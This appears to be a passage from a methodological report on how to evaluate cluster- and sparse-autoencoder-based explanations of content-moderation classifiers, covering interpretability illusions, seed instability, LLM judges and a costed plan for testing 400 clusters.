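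| Checking | Read a random sample from each cluster | Read examples at several strengths, for up to thousands of features | Compare with human labels |

Predefined concepts are the obvious choice for a regulator who asks whether a classifier treats threats differently from insults, because the regulator has already named them. Their error rates can also be measured, which is much harder for names given to clusters or features afterwards. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut needs a method that can discover concepts. SAE features are better suited than clusters to a shortcut that affects many otherwise different comments, such as the academic style in Anthropic's data, because clustering might scatter those comments across dozens of groups.

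Clusters are easier to work with than sparse features when time is short. An analyst can read samples from 50 clusters in a day or two, but not from 6,144 features. In SAEfarer's example, each token activated eight features, so a comment of 50 tokens could activate up to 400 different features, too many to show to someone appealing its removal.

The methods can also be combined. A developer might use an SAE to find that quotations are common among false alarms, as in the comment about the fries. Civil Comments has no label for quotation, so the developer could have people label a few thousand comments for it, train a concept model on them, and measure the model's accuracy before using it in an explanation.

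## Why looking at a few clusters misleads

Analysts usually have too many clusters or sparse features to read them all. A common shortcut is to run K-means once, open a dozen of the 100 clusters, name the clear ones, and print word clouds for the best four. The analyst then reports that the classifier has learned concepts such as threats and slurs. This is an ad-hoc check, meaning that it has no rule for choosing examples, nothing to compare them with, and no result that would count as failure.

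Ad-hoc checks are good for finding obvious bugs. If a cluster contains the same advertisement 400 times, the analyst forgot to remove duplicates. If a cluster in an English dataset is entirely German, the language filter failed. One example is enough to prove that such a bug exists. Ad-hoc checks also produce hypotheses. In 2024, Yu and colleagues began to suspect that RoBERTa associated religion with toxicity after looking at one comment and its cluster.

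The claim that a classifier has learned a set of concepts is much harder to support by looking at a few clusters. That claim is about all the clusters and how the model uses them, and four word clouds are weak evidence about either.

### Chosen examples

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used SAEs to extract up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They introduce the results with four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. They say that they picked these four for being easy to interpret and that the four are not representative. They analyze randomly sampled features separately. Someone who saw only the four would get too good an impression of the features as a whole. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

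Yu and colleagues illustrate VQLC, their vector quantization method, with six word clouds from a Qwen model that classifies news. One shows the names of baseball players and another the names of football clubs. The six clouds cover 1.5% of the codebook's 400 entries. They show that some of the clusters are readable, but an analyst could find six equally clear ones even if only 20 of the 400 made sense.

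Word clouds also hide part of each cluster. Yu and colleagues remove punctuation and common function words before displaying a cluster, so a reader can't tell whether its comments share only their punctuation. Because a word cloud shows words without their sentences, the reader can't tell whether the comments use a slur or quote it either.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

An analyst who names a cluster after reading some of its examples can nearly always find a name that fits them, but that name may not fit other data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this happens in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT, without fine-tuning it, and saved the classification token's last-layer vector for each sentence. To interpret a neuron (one of the vector's 768 entries), they read the ten sentences in a dataset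 with the highest values for it.

Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who had used just one of these datasets would have confidently given the neuron a clear name. On average, the researchers found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

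Another experiment tested whether neurons were special. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction or a random draw.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest in a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

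Random directions were as easy to interpret as neurons, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is no evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the pattern. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (last row), so someone working alone could easily make the same mistake. Annotators also differed a lot in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 per set to 1.6.

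Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the top sentences along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood in each.

Clustering avoids part of this problem because it looks for neighbourhoods. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the term "local concepts" for concepts that exist only as clusters and have no direction of their own. A cluster of threats could be a real local concept, but its name may still hold only for the dataset. For example, an analyst might build the cluster from comments on news sites and call it "threats against politicians", but comments from a gaming forum that fall in the same region might be friendly trash talk.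 If the concept has no direction, removing the direction of the centroid tests something other than that concept.

### Harmful prompts and their harmless copies

Reading a cluster's members can't show what else would have fallen into it if the dataset had been different. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give an example in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the final-token vectors of general language models. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were right more than 98% of the time.

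The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful. With Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, a dataset of harmful prompts, a probe correctly classified 99.5% of the original prompts but only 20.6% of the harmless copies. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the copies, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had mainly learned how people phrase harmful requests in that dataset.

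Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84 to 100% of the time on the original data, so high accuracy on that data did not require any understanding of harm.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions for three models. In all three, the harmful prompts and their harmless copies clustered together, while prompts from other datasets formed separate clusters. An analyst with only the original data would have found a neat cluster, read ten requests for help with weapons or hacking, and called it "harmful requests". The name would have fit every member, but a question about baking bread could still have landed in the same cluster.

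The models may still represent harm. A two-dimensional plot keeps only the two directions in which the vectors vary most, and information about harm may lie in others. When the researchers asked the same models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. That test did not include the harmless copies, but unlike the probes, the models had no labelled examples from which to learn the datasets' phrasing. A classifier fine-tuned for moderation might also separate bombs from bread more clearly. The analyst would have to check, because the members of the cluster look the same either way.

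### Readable groups in untrained models

Threats and harmless comments can form separate groups in a classifier's representations even if the classifier didn't learn to separate them. An experiment on the language model Olmo 3 7B illustrates this. Researchers used 39 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages, starting before any training. For each of seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and privacy violations, they averaged the vectors of 1,000 harmful prompts and of 1,000 harmless ones, then took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one. Even with the model's initial random weights, this direction separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones with a very high AUC.

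The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and used different words, which was enough for a model with random weights to separate them, even though it had learned nothing about violence. Such a model still turns the same word into the same starting vector. Its layers scramble these vectors without erasing the differences between them, so texts with the same words end up with similar representations.

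When the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts, the AUC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm. For violence and privacy, it stayed close to its maximum even before training. The clearest result came from Wang and colleagues' pairs of harmful prompts and harmless copies, on which the untrained model was close to chance and later checkpoints did better. So training added information about harm, but the ordinary test could not distinguish this information from a difference in vocabulary.

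The untrained model's directions even seemed to form a taxonomy. Those for violence, financial crime, other non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons were similar to each other, while the one for privacy was less similar to them. An analyst who saw this pattern only in the trained model could easily have mistaken it for something the model had learned about harm.

Readability scores have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Like Weng and colleagues, they measured how well a language model's description of each feature predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, the trained and random versions often had similar scores. But features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific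 words and, unlike those from trained models, did not become more abstract in later layers. The scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "responds to the word 'knife'" is easy to confirm.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead, fixing some of its parts at random values or keeping them close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether features can be used to make precise changes to a model's output, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Without this comparison, the 0.90 would look like strong evidence that training had found meaningful features.

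In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four SAE designs tested accounted for 71% of the variation in the vectors but found only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. In content moderation, such SAEs would miss the rare harms that are hardest to find by other means.

These results are about directions and sparse features, but clusters from an untrained classifier would probably be readable too, since comments that share a slur would have similar vectors. Without a comparison to those clusters, a readable cluster from the trained classifier shows only that its comments have something in common.

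### One random seed

K-means and SAEs both start from random values set by a number called a seed. An analyst who runs either method only once can't tell which clusters would reappear with another seed. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that standard topic-clustering software often reaches an adjusted Rand index of only about 0.72 between runs, where 1 means identical clusters.

SAE features can be much less stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared just 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs trained on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs with that model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other.

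A feature could have a convincing name and still not reappear in another run. In one run, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and its description scored 0.56. Features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but there were many exceptions.

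Unstable features may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features were either in nearly all of them or in almost none. The unstable ones were often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features.

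The individual features changed from run to run, but the unstable ones together covered much the same part of the vector space each time. The SAEs had divided the same information in different ways. K-means can do something similar when it splits a continuous cloud of hostile comments. One run might separate mockery from insults, and another might separate short comments from long ones.

Clusters are not always this unstable. In *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025), clusters of short texts stayed fairly consistent when the researchers changed the seed or used only 80% of the data, especially with more than ten clusters. Analysts can also check more directly whether a conclusion holds when they repeat the clustering. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) found that most of one model's reasoning traces fell into just one of four clusters. The researchers repeated K-means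 from 50 random starting points, and the traces fell mainly into the matching cluster in 42 of the runs. That is good evidence for the finding, but an analyst who ran K-means only once could have got one of the eight runs that didn't show it.

### No result that would count as failure

Naming a few clusters after reading them cannot show that a classifier lacks a concept, because the analyst chooses each name to fit what the cluster contains. If a cluster contains only threats, the analyst names it "threats". If it also contains insults, the name becomes "hostile comments", and if it makes no sense, the analyst opens another one. Every named cluster would therefore have a suitable name even if the classifier didn't distinguish threats from insults at all.

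Neuroscientists had a similar problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The experiment tested whether the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with patterns of activation at each layer. Several correlations passed the usual test for statistical significance, although the model had never learned anything about sentiment.

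An analyst who searches many clusters for unusually high false-alarm rates can find some by chance. Suppose there are 100 clusters, none of which has a true false-alarm rate above the average. If the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear to have a problem. Showing only those five, with plausible names, would make chance results look like real weaknesses of the classifier.

Correcting for the number of tests would solve this problem, and it removes the false correlations in the BERT example. It does not help when an effect is real but unrelated to what the model learned, as with the harm directions in the untrained Olmo model. Those directions separated the prompts far better than chance. Only the comparison with an untrained model shows that the separation is weak evidence of learning.

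### Telling real clusters from decoys

Clusters can fail the decoy test. One experiment applied the test to clusters of individual token vectors from a middle layer of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. K-means first sorted the vectors into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, a language model saw two sets of 20 text snippets, one drawn from a single cluster and the other from 20 different clusters. It had to pick the set from the single cluster, so guessing would be right half the time.

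It was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% of the time for features from an SAE with 65,536 features. The comparison favoured the clusters, because each real set contained the 20 snippets closest to the centroid. With 64 clusters, these were the top 0.01% of roughly 161,000 candidates. The average SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 snippets included many weak examples.

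The 97% is good evidence that the most typical members of a cluster have something in common. It is much weaker evidence about the other members, and no evidence about whether the model uses what they share, because the judge saw only text and the test didn't use the model's output. Several of the clusters consisted of the word "in", which makes them easy to recognise whatever the model does with them. Clusters from Sentence-BERT, which has no access to the model under study, could also pass, as could clusters from an untrained network that groups identical words. In a moderation dataset where most comments are harmless, 20 insults would be easy to tell from 20 mixed snippets even if nothing distinguished them from other toxic clusters.

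In a separate test of the model's behaviour, the researcher replaced the vector of the last token in a prompt with one pointing in the direction of a cluster's centroid. In one example, a line of code ended in "import java", and the centroid came from a cluster of the word "org" in similar lines. The model then continued as if the line had ended in "org". This shows that the output depends on the vector, which holds a great deal of information about the word, but not that the model treats the members of the cluster as a group. The report of the experiment also gives only two such examples.

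### Judges who know the verdict

Yu and colleagues asked language models to judge explanations of individual verdicts. For each combination of dataset and classifier, they took 50 texts and retrieved the cluster that VQLC, K-means and LACOAT assigned to each. Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek ranked the three clusters from 1 (best) to 3, with ties allowed. The order of the clusters was random. These are the average ranks on the Jigsaw toxicity data:

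| Classifier | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT | Agreement (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.84 | 2.25 | 2.01 | 0.70 |
| BERT | 1.72 | 2.48 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 | 1.63 | 2.80 | 1.58 | 0.72 |
| Qwen | 1.88 | 2.10 | 2.07 | 0.78 |

VQLC had the best average for three of the four classifiers. Its differences from LACOAT on BERT and Llama 2 were smaller than the variation between runs with different seeds, so those two comparisons are close to a tie. K-means came last every time.

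The last column is Kendall's W, which measures how similar the judges' rankings were. Without ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $m$ is the number of judges and $n$ the number of methods. To get $S$, add up the ranks each method received, subtract the average of these totals from each, and sum the squares. Identical rankings give 1. If two judges rank the methods 1, 2, 3 and the third swaps the first two, the totals are 4, 5 and 9, so $S$ is 14 and $W$ is 0.78. Random rankings by three judges would average 0.33. The judges therefore agreed far more than chance would predict.

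But the judges could agree for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The prompt gave them the comment, the classifier's verdict, and either five sentences or up to ten words from each cluster. (Yu and colleagues write that the judges also saw the correct label, though their prompt template does not include it.) A judge who knew that the verdict was "toxic" could look for the cluster that best justified it. The instruction to choose the cluster that best matched the comment's topic or meaning encouraged this. Even a cluster from Sentence-BERT might have been chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to testing faithfulness with human ratings applies equally to ratings by language models.

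The study also had no random or deliberately wrong cluster for comparison. Ranks only show which of the three explanations the judges preferred, and one can come first even if all three are poor. Yu and colleagues used the rank that at least two judges gave and excluded texts without such a majority. Excluding them removed some of the hardest cases, but the filter was not strict, because at least two of three judges would match 78% of the time if they ranked a method at random.

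The judges' preferences also differed from the results of the ablation test. For BERT, K-means had the worst average rank, but removing its directions changed 54.3% of the verdicts on toxic comments, compared with 50.6% for LACOAT and 49.8% for VQLC. A developer who chose a method by its average rank would have rejected the one with the largest effect on this classifier. That effect doesn't make K-means the most faithful method, since removing any direction that separates toxic from harmless comments can change verdicts.

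## What a systematic evaluation would require

The statement "this classifier has learned these concepts" combines several claims. Each can be false while the others are true, so a systematic evaluation tests them separately. For each claim, the analyst decides in advance what to measure, what to compare the result with, and what result would refute the claim.

| Claim | Measure | Baseline | Refuted if |
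|---|---|---|---|
| The clusters are stable | Overlap between matching clusters across repeated runs | Clusters of artificial data without groups | The overlap is no greater than in the artificial data |
| The names are right | Accuracy of people who use a name to pick out unseen members | Names swapped between clusters | Swapped names work as well |
| The set covers the decisions | Share of flagged comments in clusters with a correct name, and share of verdicts that the centroids preserve | One average vector per class | Most flagged comments fall outside these clusters, or the class averages preserve as many verdicts |
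| The concepts affect the verdict | Change in score after altering what distinguishes the cluster | Random sets of flagged comments | The change is within the range of the random sets |
| The explanation helps someone | Accuracy of moderators' decisions or developers' predictions | No explanation, or the name of another cluster of the same class | The correct name does no better than either |

Dhara and Sheth preferred representative cases to automated tests of faithfulness because cases connect directly to situations moderators face. An evaluation can keep this advantage by drawing its cases at random from correct flags, false alarms and missed harmful content.

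### Separate data for discovery and testing

The analyst splits the comments into a discovery set and a test set before clustering. They use the discovery set to choose the layer and $K$, form the clusters and name them, then use the test set once to check the results. Each test comment goes to the cluster with the nearest centroid.

Copies of the same comment have to stay on one side of the split, or people will be tested on comments that the cluster namers have already read. Keeping all comments by one author on the same side is also safer, since a cluster might reflect that author's style.

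*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this kind of split for SAE features, with about 500,000 tokens on each side, taken from separate articles. A language model named each feature from its strongest examples and some weaker ones. A different model then used the name to predict where the feature was active in the other articles. The two models also swapped roles, which helps show whether a result depends on which model wrote the names.

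### Stability

To test stability, the analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the discovery set, with replacement, and clusters it from a new random seed. Then the analyst assigns one fixed set of comments to both the old and the new clusters, and matches the clusters one to one. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of comments in both clusters divided by the number in either. Two clusters of 100 comments that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

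*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests calling a result stable only if it averages at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples. This guideline is for circuits, which are sets of connections inside a model that carry out a task. It would be strict for clusters, since two clusters of 100 comments each would have to share 89 to reach 0.8.

A comparison with chance is necessary, but it is an easy test to pass. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much circuits changed when researchers made different reasonable choices in their analysis. The instability was 0.27 for the discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones but still changed considerably. For clusters, random groups are an even weaker baseline, because two random sets of 100 comments out of 40,000 would rarely share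 more than one. The analyst can instead generate artificial vectors from a single bell-shaped cloud, with the same averages and correlations as the real ones, and cluster those. If the real clusters are no more stable than the artificial ones, K-means may be dividing a continuous cloud.

Repeating the clustering on the same data with new seeds shows how much of the variation comes from the algorithm alone. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) used this baseline when it grouped the features of image models. It also compared cluster sizes between training runs and found a rank correlation of 0.95 for one method and 0.22 for another, so a cluster's size can depend on the run.

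An evaluation should report stability separately for large and small clusters. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five SAEs with different seeds and found that frequently used concepts reappeared, while rarely used ones were highly unstable. The number of concepts also affects stability. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3% of features between runs of an SAE with only 15 features. A developer could therefore improve stability by choosing a small $K$, but the clusters might then miss rare threats.

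Cluster names can stay similar from run to run even if the clusters themselves change. *Unsupervised Multimodal Intent Discovery via MLLM-Guided Concept Generation and Semantic Propagation* (2026) repeated its whole procedure with five seeds and measured how similar the resulting names were. In moderation, most names would concern some form of abuse, so even unrelated names would look similar. An evaluation would therefore need to compare the measured similarity with the similarity between randomly paired names.

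### Predicting membership from a name

People who did not write the cluster names should test them. Each tester receives a name and its definition, reads unseen comments one at a time, and decides whether each comment belongs to the cluster. Testers work alone and do not know the classifier's decision.

An evaluation should check whether an explanation misses members of its cluster and whether it fits items from other clusters. *Explaining Black-Box Clustering Pipelines With Cluster-Explorer* (2024) measures the first with "coverage", the share of a cluster's members that fit its explanation, and the second with "separation error", the share of matching items that belong to other clusters. A test that contains only members cannot detect the second error, so broad explanations do well on it. In an example from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a neuron responded to "don't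 stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly.

The test therefore has to include near misses, meaning comments from neighbouring clusters. For a cluster named "threats", these might be news reports of violence or insults that contain no threat. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) shows how often an accurate name fits more than one feature. Experts had named 722 SAE features but used only 235 different names. About 82% of the features shared a name with at least one other, and 101 were named "plural nouns".

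McCann proposes a discrimination score, which for clusters becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g=1}^{k}\Pr\bigl[J(t^+) > J(t_g^-)\bigr]$$

Here $J(t)$ is a judge's rating of how well comment $t$ fits the name, $t^+$ is a random member of the cluster, and $t_g^-$ is a random member of the neighbouring cluster $g$. If "threats" fits two clusters equally well, the score for that pair is about 0.5, even if the name is accurate.

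Reading neighbouring clusters side by side also helps people name them. In *DECODE* (2026), a reviewer compared two SAE features, one active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other only on "state". Each explanation was accurate, but the reviewer could see that the boundary was arbitrary only by comparing the two. In the same study, names suggested by language models influenced reviewers when the examples were ambiguous, so people naming clusters should read the comments before they see any suggestions.

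Testers might succeed without using the name. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees a feature's name and a text with some marked tokens, then decides whether those tokens fit the name. The software had marked more tokens in the wrong examples (3.6 on average) than in the right ones (1.9). A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the wrong examples, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong examples) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which read the names.

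A test with comments could leak the answer in a similar way, for example if the software shortened the cluster's members but showed the other comments in full. Chen's remedy is to count a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the name, and scores from shuffled names do not. In one of Chen's tests without such clues, the scorer's predictions correlated with a feature's activity at 0.331 with the real explanation and at 0.013 with a shuffled one.

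The test can also be run in reverse. Someone who has seen only a cluster's name writes new comments that fit it, and the analyst checks whether they land in the cluster. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a related test in which language models wrote new texts similar to those that activated an SAE feature, and the researchers checked whether the feature was active on them. Eight features had scored above 0.9 on a standard test of their names but were never active on the new texts. For three of them, the cause may have been how the new texts began. A cluster named "threats" could fail the same way if it contained only threats in the style of one forum.

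### Disagreement and clusters without names

When testers' answers don't match the clusters, checking whether the testers agreed with each other before discussing their answers helps to explain why. If they agreed, the cluster's name is clear but wrong. If they disagreed, the name may be too vague, or the comments may be hard to judge.

Namers need the option to leave a cluster unnamed. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) told the 72 participants in its user study to write "no pattern" if they could not name a set of images. The results should count such answers. If namers find a name for 60 of 100 clusters and 57 of those names pass the test, the pass rate is 95% of the named clusters but only 57% of all clusters.

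### Clio's review of 183 clusters

The largest precedent for checking cluster names on harmful content is a review at Anthropic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that shows how people use the company's AI model Claude. Claude summarises each conversation, an embedding model turns the summaries into vectors, K-means groups them, and Claude writes a title for each cluster.

The reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, or about 32 per cluster. Of these clusters, 100 came from random conversations and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The titles were accurate for 99% of the random clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The inaccurate titles for flagged clusters usually described the type of harm too generically.

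The number of readings makes this much stronger evidence than a few chosen examples. But the reviewers judged whether cluster titles matched the clusters' contents, which is easier than using a title to separate members from near misses. Tamkin and colleagues note that several clusters may describe the same behaviour.

The 96% figure also measures only how accurately the titles describe conversations. Clio's clusters, like the Sentence-BERT clusters of errors, come from a separate embedding model, not from the internal vectors of Anthropic's safety classifiers. A title such as "requests for violent fiction" can be accurate even if the classifier reacted to a swear word.

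### Coverage and errors

Cluster names can be correct and still describe only a minority of the classifier's decisions, so an evaluation should also measure coverage. The simplest measure is the share of flagged comments that belong to clusters whose names passed the test. K-means assigns every comment to a cluster, even one that lies unusually far from every centroid, so such comments should count as uncovered.

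The analyst can also replace each comment's vector with its cluster's centroid, run the remaining layers, and count how many verdicts stay the same. Le Bail and colleagues used this kind of replacement to measure completeness for sparse features. The overall figure can be misleading when harm is rare. Dhara and Sheth's classifier passed 92% of its test comments, so replacing every vector with that of one harmless comment would preserve 92% of the verdicts. The analyst should report the figure for flagged comments separately, and repeat the test using two vectors, the averages of flagged and passed comments, instead of the 400 centroids. If the two averages preserve as many verdicts, the finer clusters add nothing to this measure.

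A systematic evaluation would also need to report separate results for false alarms and missed harm. For each cluster of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared how often safety classifiers flagged the conversations with Claude's rating of how concerning they were. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Where they diverged, the false alarms included CV advice, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit content.

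Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the CVs triggered the classifier because they contained personal information, which also appears in attempts to track people. Removing the contact details from some CVs and running the classifier again would test this.

Groups that classifiers often wrongly flag need extra sampling. At the error rate of Dhara and Sheth's classifier, 40,000 test comments would include about 1,180 false alarms. If 5% of these mentioned Muslims, those 59 comments might be spread over dozens of clusters, and a random sample of clusters could miss most of them.

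### Effects on the verdict, and ConceptSMILE

To test whether a named concept affects the classifier's decision, the analyst alters the part of the representation that distinguishes the cluster from other flagged comments, preferably at an earlier layer. The analyst then compares the change in score with the change from doing the same for random sets of flagged comments. The test should use comments that were not used to form the cluster, and the analyst has to correct for testing many clusters.

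Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, provide a precedent for auditing concepts one by one. They used 40 photographs of the retina and two AI systems that score each image for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. They divided each image into about seven regions, blacked out 50 different combinations, and recorded how the concept scores changed. Their audit has five parts:

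- Attribution accuracy is whether the regions that influence a concept score match the medically relevant ones.
- Fidelity is how well a simpler model predicts the changes in the score.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence they removed and how far the score changed.
- Stability is whether the explanation stays the same after they add a date or a hospital logo.
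- Consistency is whether repeated runs on the same image give the same result.

Reliability depended strongly on the concept, so a single average for each system would have hidden important differences. In the main set of faithfulness tests, only 7 of the 24 correlations were statistically significant. Four of these were for blood vessels in the system that describes images in words, and that system had no significant results for lesions or the optic disc. In the other system, a date had little effect on explanations for the optic disc, but a logo changed most of the explanation for blood vessels.

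A moderation team could adapt the stability test by adding an emoji or an email signature to a comment and checking whether its cluster changes. The team would need to change the faithfulness test, because Mollapour and colleagues measured changes in the concept scores, not in a diagnosis. A concept score may respond correctly to a threat without affecting the toxicity score. The study also used only ten images from each of four datasets, so it is more useful as a guide to organising an audit than as evidence of how reliable such concepts usually are.

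### Whether the explanation helps

*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether additional information helps people moderate hate speech. One hundred people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform each judged about 63 posts. Some saw tags for the intent of a passage, such as a threat, and others saw tags for the groups it mentioned. The study also included random tags and a version with no tags.

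| Information shown | Accuracy | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent tags | 79% | 3.81 | 33 |
| Random intent tags | 66% | 2.69 | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 3.46 | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 2.54 | 40 |
| No tags | 67% | not asked | 27 |

Intent tags improved accuracy by 12 percentage points over no tags. Group tags improved it by only one point, although people rated them nearly as helpful as intent tags. An evaluation that measured only perceived helpfulness would have greatly overrated group tags. All the tags also slowed people down, which matters to a platform with thousands of posts to review.

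The random tags are a useful control because they show that highlighting alone did not improve accuracy. But the tags in the study described the posts and did not explain a classifier's decisions. The tagging system was trained on a language model's annotations and had no access to a classifier's internal vectors. The posts were also relatively clear cases, since at least four of five senior moderators had agreed on each.

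To test cluster names, an evaluation could show moderators no explanation, the correct name, or the name of another cluster of the same class. The last condition is important because any name that suggests abuse reveals that the classifier flagged the comment, and this alone might make moderators agree with the classifier more often. Separate results for correct flags and false alarms would show whether the names help moderators find mistakes or make them trust the classifier too much.

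For developers, a better measure is whether an explanation helps them predict what the model will do. Sun and colleagues tested this for ECO-Concept, their classifier with built-in concepts. People predicted its verdict on news articles correctly 71% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. For beer reviews, accuracy rose from 81% to 98%. Some of the gain may have come from explanations that revealed the verdict, because people saw the explanation for each text before predicting the verdict on it. A stricter test would have developers study some explanations and then predict verdicts on new comments without seeing explanations for them.

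### A plan for 400 clusters

Suppose a platform wants to evaluate 400 clusters from layer 8 of its toxicity classifier. It collects 80,000 distinct comments, using half to find the clusters and half to test them. It then divides the clusters into three bands by size and samples each band separately.

| Size band | Clusters | Average size | Share of comments | Clusters tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
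| Large (over 250) | 40 | 500 | 50% | 40 |
| Medium (50 to 250) | 160 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Small (under 50) | 200 | 20 | 10% | 40 |

Two people name each of the 120 sampled clusters after reading 20 random members and 10 comments from neighbouring clusters. They first work separately, then agree on a name or record that there is none. Three testers judge 40 unseen comments per cluster, made up of 20 members, 10 near misses and 10 random comments from elsewhere. If a cluster has fewer than 20 unseen members, the testers read all of them.

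The analyst sets the pass mark in advance. By majority vote, testers must accept at least 80% of the members and at most 2 of the 10 near misses. If testers decided by coin toss, about one cluster in 3,000 would pass. The random comments help diagnose failures. If testers accept the near misses but reject the random comments, the name is too broad.

A pass is still weak evidence about any single cluster. If testers accept 16 of 20 members, the share of the whole cluster that fits the name could still be as low as 60%, at 95% confidence. The totals for each band are more precise.

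People in Carvallo and colleagues' study took between 27 and 40 seconds per post. At 30 seconds per comment, or 40 in the moderator study, the work would take about seven weeks for one full-time person:

| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2 people, 120 clusters, 30 comments each, plus 5 minutes per name | 80 |
| Testing names | 3 people, 120 clusters, 40 comments each | 120 |
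| Testing swapped names | 3 people, 12 clusters, 40 comments each | 12 |
| Errors and groups | 3 people, 300 false alarms and 300 comments that mention groups | 15 |
| Moderator study | 90 people, 60 comments each | 60 |
| Total | | 287 |

Naming and testing all 400 clusters would take about 670 hours instead of 200. The stability and ablation tests need computer time but no additional reading.

The results might look like this, with all numbers invented. Each of the last two columns counts only clusters that also passed the earlier tests.

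| Size band | Tested | No name | Name failed | Name passed | Also stable | Also affects verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 40 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 22 | 9 |
| Medium | 40 | 3 | 5 | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Small | 40 | 2 | 2 | 36 | 14 | 3 |
| Estimated share of clusters | | 7% | 10% | 83% | 49% | 16% |
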